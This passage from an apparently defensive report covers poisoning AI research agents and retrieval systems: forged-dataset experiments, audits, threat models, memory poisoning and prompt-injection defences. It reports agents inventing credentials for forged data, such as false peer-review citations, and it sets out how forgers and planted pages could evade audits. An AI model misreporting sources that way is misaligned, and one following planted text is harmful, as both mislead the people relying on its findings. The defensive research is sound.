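The attacker's aim made no measurable difference to the success rate. The "reject" forgeries succeeded in 60.4 per cent of runs and the "exaggerate" forgeries in 58.2 per cent, counting false results both with and without a caveat.

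The choice of agent mattered much more. Full success was 62.0 per cent with Gemini, 55.3 per cent with Claude and 31.3 per cent with Codex. Codex flagged problems most often, in 11.3 per cent of runs compared with 2.0 per cent for Gemini, but this explains at most nine of the 31 percentage points between their success rates. The rest must come from runs in which Codex didn't find the forgery, left it out or added a caveat.

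Full success ranged by topic from 35.6 per cent for self-driving cars to 68.9 per cent for generative AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that some prompts about self-driving cars told the agent to examine differences in how accidents are reported, while research on AI and motivation is new and its findings conflict. Both explanations are plausible, but each topic also had its own forgeries, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference.

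### Finding, choosing and recognising

The critical prompt reduced the rate at which agents downloaded the forgery to 76.7 per cent, from 90.7 per cent with the minimal prompt. It did not reliably help them recognise the forgery. They flagged a problem in 3.3 per cent of runs with the minimal prompt, 8.7 per cent with the targeted prompt and 6.0 per cent with the critical prompt. The researchers conclude that prompts affect which dataset an agent retrieves but not whether it recognises a dataset as poisoned. They also suggest that the attack's success may depend more on retrieval than on reasoning.

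The second suggestion goes further than their numbers. If the critical prompt had affected only downloads, the rate of false conclusions would have been

0.767 × (61.3 / 90.7) ≈ 52 per cent

The actual rate was 26.7 per cent. Fewer downloads therefore explain about 10 points of the 35-point fall, and the other 25 come from what agents did with the forgery after downloading it. They often set it aside because it was too weak statistically or didn't suit the methods in the prompt, and sometimes because it hadn't been peer-reviewed. Only the lack of peer review has much to do with whether the data are genuine. A critical prompt might therefore be much less effective against a forgery made to fit the usual methods.

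An agent has to find a falsified dataset before it can use it, and the agents searched poorly. Some searched for a single word such as "fertility" and got so many results that they missed the falsified dataset, while others used queries too narrow to return it. An attacker could try to raise a dataset's search ranking, as website owners do for their sites, and Gyevnár and colleagues expect this to happen.

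An attacker can sometimes avoid competing for rank by adding text to a page that already ranks well. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports with citations. On many common topics, these agents kept returning to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. With as few as 13 words added to one such page, the attacker's text could turn up in 57 to 76 per cent of runs on a topic and be cited in 38 to 51 per cent of the reports. Excluding pages written by users blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

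### Doubting the genuine dataset

In some runs, the agent found both the original dataset and the forgery but criticised the methods of the original. The forged documentation had made such criticism more likely. In the motivation topic, it described supposed flaws in the original study and improvements that nobody had made. CorruptRAG's passages discredit correct texts in a similar way.

Agents also invented credentials for the forged datasets. One wrote that a forged dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning that the researchers had published their plan before collecting data. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the forged dataset, when the paper cited only the original dataset.

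*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents that analyse an organisation's data, which have no rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. In the paper's example, a genuine note says to use revenue figures as stored, a planted file says to multiply them by 1.5, and the agent follows the planted file. A company could fix this by ranking its sources, but an agent on an open platform would first have to work out which of two similar datasets is the original.

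### A sceptical persona and a provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences that any scientist could add to an agent's instructions. They made another 450 runs with the minimal prompts, 150 without a defence and 150 with each defence. The first defence was a persona, a description of the agent as an honest, critical and statistically rigorous scientist. The second kept the persona and added an audit of each dataset's provenance, with five checks that the agent combined into a risk score:

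1. Find credible papers that use the dataset.
2. Look at signs of popularity, such as stars, downloads and citations.
3. Run simple statistics to find anomalies, such as impossible values.
4. Compare the dataset with others on the same subject.
5. Consider whether somebody has manipulated the data on purpose.

The table gives the results as percentages of runs.

| Outcome | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
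|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the forgery | 86.0 | 80.7 | 40.0 |
| False results, with or without a caveat | 77.3 | 55.3 | 8.7 |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0 | 30.7 | 77.3 |

With the persona, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.7 per cent of runs. Another 38.7 per cent contained false results with a caveat or a partial detection. A caveat helps only if the scientist reads it and takes it seriously.

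With the audit, the number of fully successful attacks fell to zero, but agents still used the forged dataset in 40 per cent of runs (60 of 150). In 13 of those runs, the agent reported false results with some warning attached. In the other 47, it either identified the manipulation or kept the false results out of its findings. An agent that uses forged data in its analysis can therefore still avoid reporting false results if it checks the data before writing its conclusions.

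If the runs were independent, zero cases in 150 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent. But they all used the same small set of forgeries, so the result is weak evidence of how the audit would handle a new one. The audit also rejected genuine datasets in three cases, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, because of real oddities in the data.

The three agents tended to miss different forgeries. If the scientist treated a warning from any one of them as a warning from all, detection would rise to 72 per cent with the persona and 96 per cent with the audit. False alarms would rise too. At 2 per cent each, three independent agents would raise one in

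1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6 per cent

of cases, which seems a fair price for research that will influence policy.

### Which checks mattered

The researchers used a regression to see which checks best predicted a high risk score. The odds ratio, the factor by which a higher score on one check multiplies the odds of a high-risk rating, was about 648 for comparison with other datasets, 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for supporting papers and 30 for popularity. If the odds start at 1 to 100, a factor of 648 raises the probability to about 87 per cent, and a factor of 30 raises it to about 23 per cent. The explicit warning about manipulation was not the strongest predictor, but judging by the agents' logs, it seems to be what made them consider manipulation at all.

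These figures show how the agents weighed the checks rather than exactly how well each check detects a forgery. The agents combined the five results into the final score, so each result was bound to predict that score to some extent. Odds ratios in the hundreds are also usually imprecise. Running the audit with one check removed at a time would show more directly which checks a scientist could do without, but the team did not do this.

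### If the attacker prepares for the audit

Nobody has tested the audit adaptively, against a forger who knows about it. The two most influential checks look for inconsistency and for crude statistical mistakes, such as values spread too evenly. A careful forger could avoid the mistakes. Comparison is harder to defeat when many genuine datasets overlap with the forged one, but the false rows in the hiring forgery were for years that the original did not cover. A forger could also upload several datasets that agree with each other.

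A related experiment suggests that this last tactic could work. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted web pages that introduced a fictitious measure for comparing products or organisations. For example, if Harrow's manager asked an agent to compare packaging suppliers, Delmont could publish an invented score that ranked it first. Over 3,520 simulated research runs, the tactic made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16 to 28 per cent of reports. The researchers then proposed a defence that labels information with its source, but found that an attacker could bypass it by spreading the planted content over several sites.

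A dataset's popularity is easier to fake than its consistency. Gyevnár and colleagues note that, of the four platforms they used, all but GitHub count downloads by a dataset's own owner. GitHub projects can have fake stars, which are marks of approval from users. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) found that fake stars surged in 2024, though they attracted real attention for less than two months. In May 2026, a malicious copy of an OpenAI project topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the copy had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The copy, which reused OpenAI's description almost word for word, was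 designed to steal passwords, but a forged dataset could gain apparent popularity the same way.

Citations in published papers take more effort to fake, but they don't prove that a dataset is sound. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examines two popular Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, that give no information about when, where, why or how anyone collected the data. Nobody has shown that the datasets are deliberate forgeries. The paper identifies 125 studies that used them to build models for predicting disease, and evidence that doctors had used three of the models. An agent looking for supporting papers would therefore have found plenty. QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the work, says journals have retracted seven of these studies. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*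 reports that new papers based on problematic Kaggle datasets have continued to appear.

Gyevnár and colleagues therefore want trusted third parties to certify that datasets are real, particularly in fields where data are easy to invent and expensive to collect. Tools for recording provenance exist, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, finds that agents seldom use them in a way that lets outsiders check the work. A certificate could establish that a particular laboratory released a dataset, but someone would still have to inspect the laboratory's records to confirm that the measurements took place.

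### How far the results carry

All five topics are social questions on which experts or the public disagree. The researchers accept that agents may be harder to mislead where the facts are better settled, but add that forgeries in specialised sciences could also be harder to spot. All the datasets were tables, so the experiment doesn't cover image or text datasets.

The download rate of 84.2 per cent is probably the figure least likely to hold elsewhere. The team told the agents to try its dataset search tool before searching the wider internet, which made them more likely to look where the forgeries were. In spot checks without this instruction, agents still searched for and downloaded datasets, but the team did not measure how often they would have found a forgery.

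The experiment also ended with the agent's report, without any scientist reading the findings, so it can't show how many scientists would have noticed a strange trend, asked where the data came from or published the result anyway. No replication or published reply has appeared. The code and audit instructions are public. The team protects the forged datasets with a password, but other researchers can request them.

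## Writing a threat model and testing defences for a document-reading system

The provenance audit stopped forgers who had not prepared for it. Whether a team should rely on such a defence depends on who might attack the team and what they could change. Security specialists record both in a threat model, along with what the attackers want and know and what the defender must protect.

An invented example shows how to write a threat model. Five analysts watch a port called Selvik for ships that break sanctions, using only open sources such as local news sites, Telegram channels, company notices, photographs and leaked spreadsheets. About 2,000 items arrive each day. An AI system discards those it classifies as irrelevant, summarises the rest, saves them in a document store and answers the analysts' questions. It also keeps notes between conversations, for instance on which sources the team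 prefers. A shipping company that uses the port knows that analysts read its website and the local channels it pays for, and wants them to believe that the oil terminal is closed for repairs.

*When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) describes how AI has changed analysts' work. A source's author once had to persuade the analyst who read it. Now an AI tool reads it first, and the author only has to influence how the tool selects, translates or ranks the material. Dekens expects the tool to produce a clean summary that omits the one post contradicting the rest, which may lead a team to spend days on the wrong person or place. Dekens offers no measurements, but hidden instructions in papers and court filings show that people already write text to influence AI tools.

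### What the analysts need to know about the attacker

The company wants to plant one false belief without anyone noticing. A company that wanted to make the system useless might flood it with junk instead, and the team would need different defences against that.

Vassilev and colleagues list four things an attacker may control: training data, queries to the model, the resources a model reads while it works, and the model itself. The shipping company controls some of the resources, namely its own pages and channels. It can't query the team's system or see the summaries, but it may guess which commercial model the team uses, subscribe to the same one and practise on it. Researchers call an attacker with full knowledge of a system "white-box", one with almost none "black-box", and anyone in between, such as this company, "gray-box".

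The team also needs to know which stages of the system an outsider's text can reach. The sorting stage is easy to overlook, but if the system discards a genuine photograph of a tanker at the terminal, no analyst will ask about it. The company can't edit other people's photographs, but if the system sorts items in batches, a command in one item could affect how the system treats the others.

As with Harrow's contract, how long the effect lasts depends on whether the text ends up in a single summary, the assistant's memory, the document store or the model's weights (the internal numbers set during training).

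Finally, the team should write down who relies on the output. The analysts send a daily brief to officials who decide whether to stop a ship. Those officials see neither the sources nor the AI's summaries, so they can't catch a mistake that the analysts have missed.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their scheme has no separate heading for how long an effect lasts or who relies on the output. Fendley and colleagues measure persistence, but they count only attacks on training as poisoning, so their threat model leaves out the document store.

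### Four frameworks and where they disagree

A team can check its threat model for gaps against published lists of attacks. The main ones are the NIST reference work by Vassilev and colleagues; *ATLAS* (2026), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE; and the Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026), from the software security foundation OWASP. Government agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand also issued joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025).

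The four frameworks put the same attack under different headings:

| Attack on the analysts | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | OWASP | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in the training corpus | Data poisoning | Poison training data | Data and model poisoning | Poisoning through inaccurate information |
| False report in the document store | Indirect prompt injection | RAG poisoning | Vector and embedding weaknesses | No separate heading |
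| Hidden command in a PDF | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Not covered |
| Instruction saved in memory | No separate heading | Context poisoning | Prompt injection | Not covered |

The second row matters most to the analysts. MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* covers both false information and injected commands, as long as the attacker places them where the system will index them. This heading fits the false report about Selvik better than NIST's does, though it also groups false statements with commands.

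Kiribuchi and colleagues object that NIST's scheme lists some attacks more than once. Model poisoning, for example, has three identification numbers because it appears under several goals and types of system. Their own scheme sorts attacks by technical method, which is easier to use, but like NIST's it puts RAG poisoning under prompt injection.

ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to do at each step, from reconnaissance to final impact. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and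 Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project, and a move to monthly releases. The grades help a team decide what to read first, but they don't measure how likely or harmful an attack is. A technique that leaves no trace may stay at "Demonstrated" long after attackers have begun to use it.

OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top risk in August 2026. The ranking combines a vote by practitioners with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The vote counts for three-quarters and the incidents for one-quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is that security teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits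 reach a public database".

That may be right, but a low count could also mean that attackers seldom use the technique or that victims seldom notice it. Vulnerability databases mostly record software flaws, and a summary that omits a photograph of a tanker would probably never appear in one. Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. OWASP's category covers any wrong output credible enough to influence a decision, whatever the cause, so some planted falsehoods may be counted as misinformation. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), written in partnership with OWASP, also stresses that the categories increasingly overlap.

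The joint guidance covers the data that organisations use to train and run AI, and recommends ten practices, including provenance records, cryptographic fingerprints and digital signatures. Some of its advice fits the evidence poorly. When there are few poisoned examples, it suggests adding clean training data to outnumber them, but in the 250-document experiment doubling the clean text made little difference to the backdoor. It also says that abrupt changes in a model's behaviour are more likely to indicate an attack, while gradual ones probably come from ordinary changes in the data. But the Selvik company wants to change the answer to one question, which would hardly affect any overall measure of performance.

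### Ranking the entry points

The analysts can now list where the company's text could enter and estimate how much harm each route might do. A simple measure is the number of misleading readings the company can expect from one attempt:

expected readings = chance of success × readings affected if it succeeds

Suppose the system produces 40 summaries and answers each working day, one of them about the terminal. A false report stays in the store for 60 working days and affects that one daily answer. A false note in the assistant's memory lasts 30 working days and affects all 40 outputs each day, or 1,200 readings in total. A false claim in the model's weights affects the answer about the terminal for a 250-day working year. The chances of success in the table are invented too, and a real team would replace them with its own test results.

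| Entry point | Cost to the company | Chance | Readings affected | Expected readings | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report in the document store | One web page | 50% | 60 | 30 | Confirmation from an independent source |
| Instruction in the assistant's memory | One web page, several tries | 2% | 1,200 | 24 | No saving of notes while reading outside text |
| False claim in the training corpus | Hundreds of pages, months of waiting | 1% | 250 | 2.5 | Comparison with another developer's model |
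| Hidden command in one file | A few minutes | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | Comparison of the page with its text layer |
| Altered photograph or scan | Hours of computing, knowledge of the model | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | A second reader of a different design |

The order of the first two rows means little, because a 3 per cent chance of reaching the memory would put that attack first, with 36 misleading readings. The gap between those two rows and a single file is much more reliable. But the company could send 100 files with hidden commands for very little money and expect ten misleading readings, and one of those commands could also reach the memory. The measure also treats all misleading readings as equal, though a wrong answer on the morning when officials decide whether to stop a tanker could do more harm than a month of earlier wrong answers.

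For the false report, the main difficulty is judging whether another source is independent. The joint guidance suggests that developers who use crawled web data trust an item only if it appears on many websites. An article copied across the roughly 150 sites of the Pravda network would pass that test. The analysts should therefore count origins instead of pages and treat ten channels that repeat the company's notice as one source. Voting over passages has the same weakness, since ten copies would get ten votes.

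### Keeping instructions apart from data

Spotlighting is one of three well-known methods meant to stop a model from obeying commands in the text it reads. It marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions, which put markers at both ends of the text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode it so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. The attack success rate fell from more than 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent in their tests. Encoding gave strong protection but suits only capable models, because weaker ones make mistakes when decoding the text.

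Training can teach a model to rank instructions by their source. Under OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions come first, the user's next, and anything in a web page or file last. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way raised its robustness by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of the training. The defence still relies on the model to identify which text counts as an instruction, and the model can make mistakes.

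CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes that decision away from the model. Suppose an analyst asks the system to summarise the day's reports on the terminal and send the result to the sanctions desk. One model receives only this request and writes a program that fetches the reports, has them summarised and emails the summary. A second model reads the reports but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from outside text, and checks each action against fixed rules. A command in a report can't add a step to the program, and the rules can block an email to an address found in a report.

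CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that handle untrusted data, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent. Its security guarantee covers actions and the movement of data. Debenedetti and colleagues say it does not cover an attack that only makes the assistant summarise an email incorrectly. CaMeL would stop a planted report from getting the analysts' files sent to the company, but the brief that reached the sanctions desk could still be wrong.

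None of these methods addresses a plain false statement, such as the company's notice that the terminal is closed.

### Limiting what the reader can do

A simpler precaution is to give the system fewer tools. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues had a model choose the tools it needed for a task before it read any outside text, and then removed the rest. This cut the attack's success rate with GPT-4o from about 58 per cent to 7.5 per cent. It can't help when the task needs the tools the attacker wants to misuse, which was true of 17 per cent of their test cases.

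OWASP moved "excessive agency", its name for unnecessary tools, permissions and autonomy, from sixth place to third in its 2026 list. The accompanying advice, as Invicti quotes it, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and make sure that nothing important breaks when somebody fools it. But a system without tools can still produce a misleading summary, as with Harrow's contract.

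The analysts can also limit the sorting stage. The system can move items it classifies as irrelevant to a folder it has no permission to empty, instead of deleting them. A command to ignore a photograph would then hide it, but an analyst could still find it.

### Signed sources and checks against the original

A digital signature lets a reader confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. The joint guidance recommends that organisations sign their original data and that whoever revises it sign the new version. It also recommends content credentials, which attach a signed history of origin and edits to a photograph or other file. The agencies give no figures for how well this works, and they warn that credentials alone can't establish whether content is true.

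Signatures would mainly help the analysts detect impersonation. A forged notice in the name of the port authority would fail the check if the authority signs its notices. The company's own notice about repairs would pass, because the company did publish it. Many useful sources, such as a resident's photograph on Telegram, will have no signature, and excluding them would remove much of the evidence against the company. A missing signature should therefore prompt a closer look, as a poor result in a provenance audit would.

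Checking a summary against the original can catch both commands and omissions, but the analysts can't check everything. Suppose they check a random 5 per cent. The chance of examining at least one of n misleading summaries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

The chance of detection is 5 per cent for a single misread file. If a false note in the memory distorts all 40 of a day's readings, the chance is 87 per cent by the end of the first day. If the note affects only two readings a day, the chance reaches 64 per cent after ten working days. Random checks are therefore good at discovering a lasting attack but will usually miss a single misread file. Every claim that could lead officials to stop or release a ship needs to be checked.

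The sample also has to include discarded items, because an analyst who compares only finished summaries with their sources won't discover what the sorting stage removed. These figures assume that the analyst notices every error, which is optimistic. There are few good measurements of how often people notice such errors, and the experiment with falsified datasets ended before any scientist had read the agents' reports.

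### Poisoned memory

Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save a false or harmful note. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes this from thread poisoning, where the attacker's instruction stays in the history of one conversation. A poisoned thread can still affect several people. In MITRE's example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, one participant's message may change how the agent responds to everyone else.

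In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how a web page or document could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. The ChatGPT app for Mac then sent the user's later conversations to Rehberger's server. OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out, but Rehberger reported that untrusted text could still make ChatGPT write to its memory. MITRE grades memory poisoning as "Demonstrated".

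A false note may look innocent. The Selvik company might get the assistant to record that the team considers the company's notices the most reliable source on the terminal. In later conversations, the note would appear among the team's genuine preferences, with nothing to connect it to the web page that produced it. The assistant would then give the company's notices more weight, even after the page was gone.

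The safest control is to stop the system from saving notes whenever its context contains outside text. This is inconvenient because analysts work with outside text for most of the day. A weaker control is to have the analyst approve each note, but people who see many harmless requests tend to approve them without much thought. Either way, each note should record its date and the documents that were open at the time, and it should expire unless somebody renews it. Expiry limits the damage from false notes that nobody notices.

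### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A defence can do well against old attacks and still fail against one designed for it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They note that many don't, because the work is slow and difficult, and that new defences often look strong until someone else tests them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, including spotlighting and methods that train a model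 to ignore commands in data. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, in which human attackers defeated every defence they faced.

The defences may still be useful despite these results. A defence that stops copied attacks leaves the team with fewer incidents to investigate. The attackers in the study could also try many times and learn from each result, while the Selvik company never sees the analysts' summaries. But the company can practise on its own subscription to the same model, so the analysts shouldn't assume that it can't refine its attacks. The study did not include CaMeL, whose guarantee comes from ordinary software instead of the model's judgement. An adaptive attack on CaMeL would have to exploit a mistake in the rules or the software, or aim for something the guarantee doesn't cover, such as a false summary.

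For their own test, the analysts could ask colleagues to play the company. These colleagues should know exactly how the defences work and have a definite goal, for example a brief which reports that the terminal is closed. They should also have a fixed number of tries, because a success rate per try can sound reassuring when the risk isn't. If each try has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

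1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Even if all 300 independent attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, and this limit would apply only to attacks like the ones the colleagues tried.

The analysts should run the same defences on ordinary reports to see how much they worsen the system's normal performance. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting robustness and accuracy together, because a defence that improves one but reduces the other isn't clearly better. A filter that blocked every planted report but also discarded a third of the genuine ones might leave the team worse informed than before.

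A test result also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE's work on scripted attacks against company chatbots, which a tester can repeat after swapping one model for another. These scripts can help show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. They can't replace colleagues who adapt their attacks, because a script only repeats attacks the defender already knows.

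### Recovery after discovery

Suppose an analyst discovers after three weeks that the notice about repairs was false. Even if the company has deleted the page by then, that would not help the team, because its system copied the page on the first day and has since produced other text from it.

The saved file is the easiest copy to find. The document store also holds passages cut from the file, along with their embeddings. If the software doesn't update its index when somebody deletes the file, a search can still return those passages. A cache, which stores earlier answers to save computing time, may repeat the old answer without a new search. The assistant's memory may contain a note based on the notice. The store may also hold translations, summaries and other channels' versions of the story as separate documents, with no link to the original.

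The team can trace most of these if each document gets an identifier on arrival and everything the system derives from it carries the same one. The joint guidance recommends a signed record that people can add to but not delete from. Such a record would show what the system made from the notice and when, and it would preserve the evidence. The system shouldn't search this record for answers, however, or the false notice would remain available permanently. The analysts could keep a sealed copy for investigators and delete everything else.

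The team should first stop the system from collecting the company's pages, or the next crawl may bring the notice back. It can then delete the derived passages, rebuild the index, empty the cache and review every note saved since the notice arrived. Restoring a backup is quicker, but is safe only if the backup predates the notice. Afterwards the analysts should ask the original questions again, in several wordings, because a reworded copy without the identifier may still be in the store. Tracing tools such as RAGForensics repeat the search for the same reason.

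Chat histories are an unreliable record of what happened. MITRE describes how an attacker with a user's login tokens could edit or delete messages to hide lasting changes to the assistant. The shipping company has no such access, but a team that also suspects a break-in needs logs that neither the assistant nor its users can change.

If the team has fine-tuned a model on its own reports, deleting the notice leaves its influence in the weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to remove the effect of specific data, both developed mainly for privacy. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data, from scratch or from a saved version. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes less computing but gives a weaker guarantee, and researchers have recovered information that a model had supposedly unlearned. A small team would probably do best to return to the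 model it had before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again on clean data.

None of this can change the daily briefs that have already been sent. For three weeks, officials received emails saying that the terminal was closed, and some may have copied the claim into their own reports. The team needs a list of who received each brief so that it can send a correction and ask whether anyone let a ship pass because of the claim.
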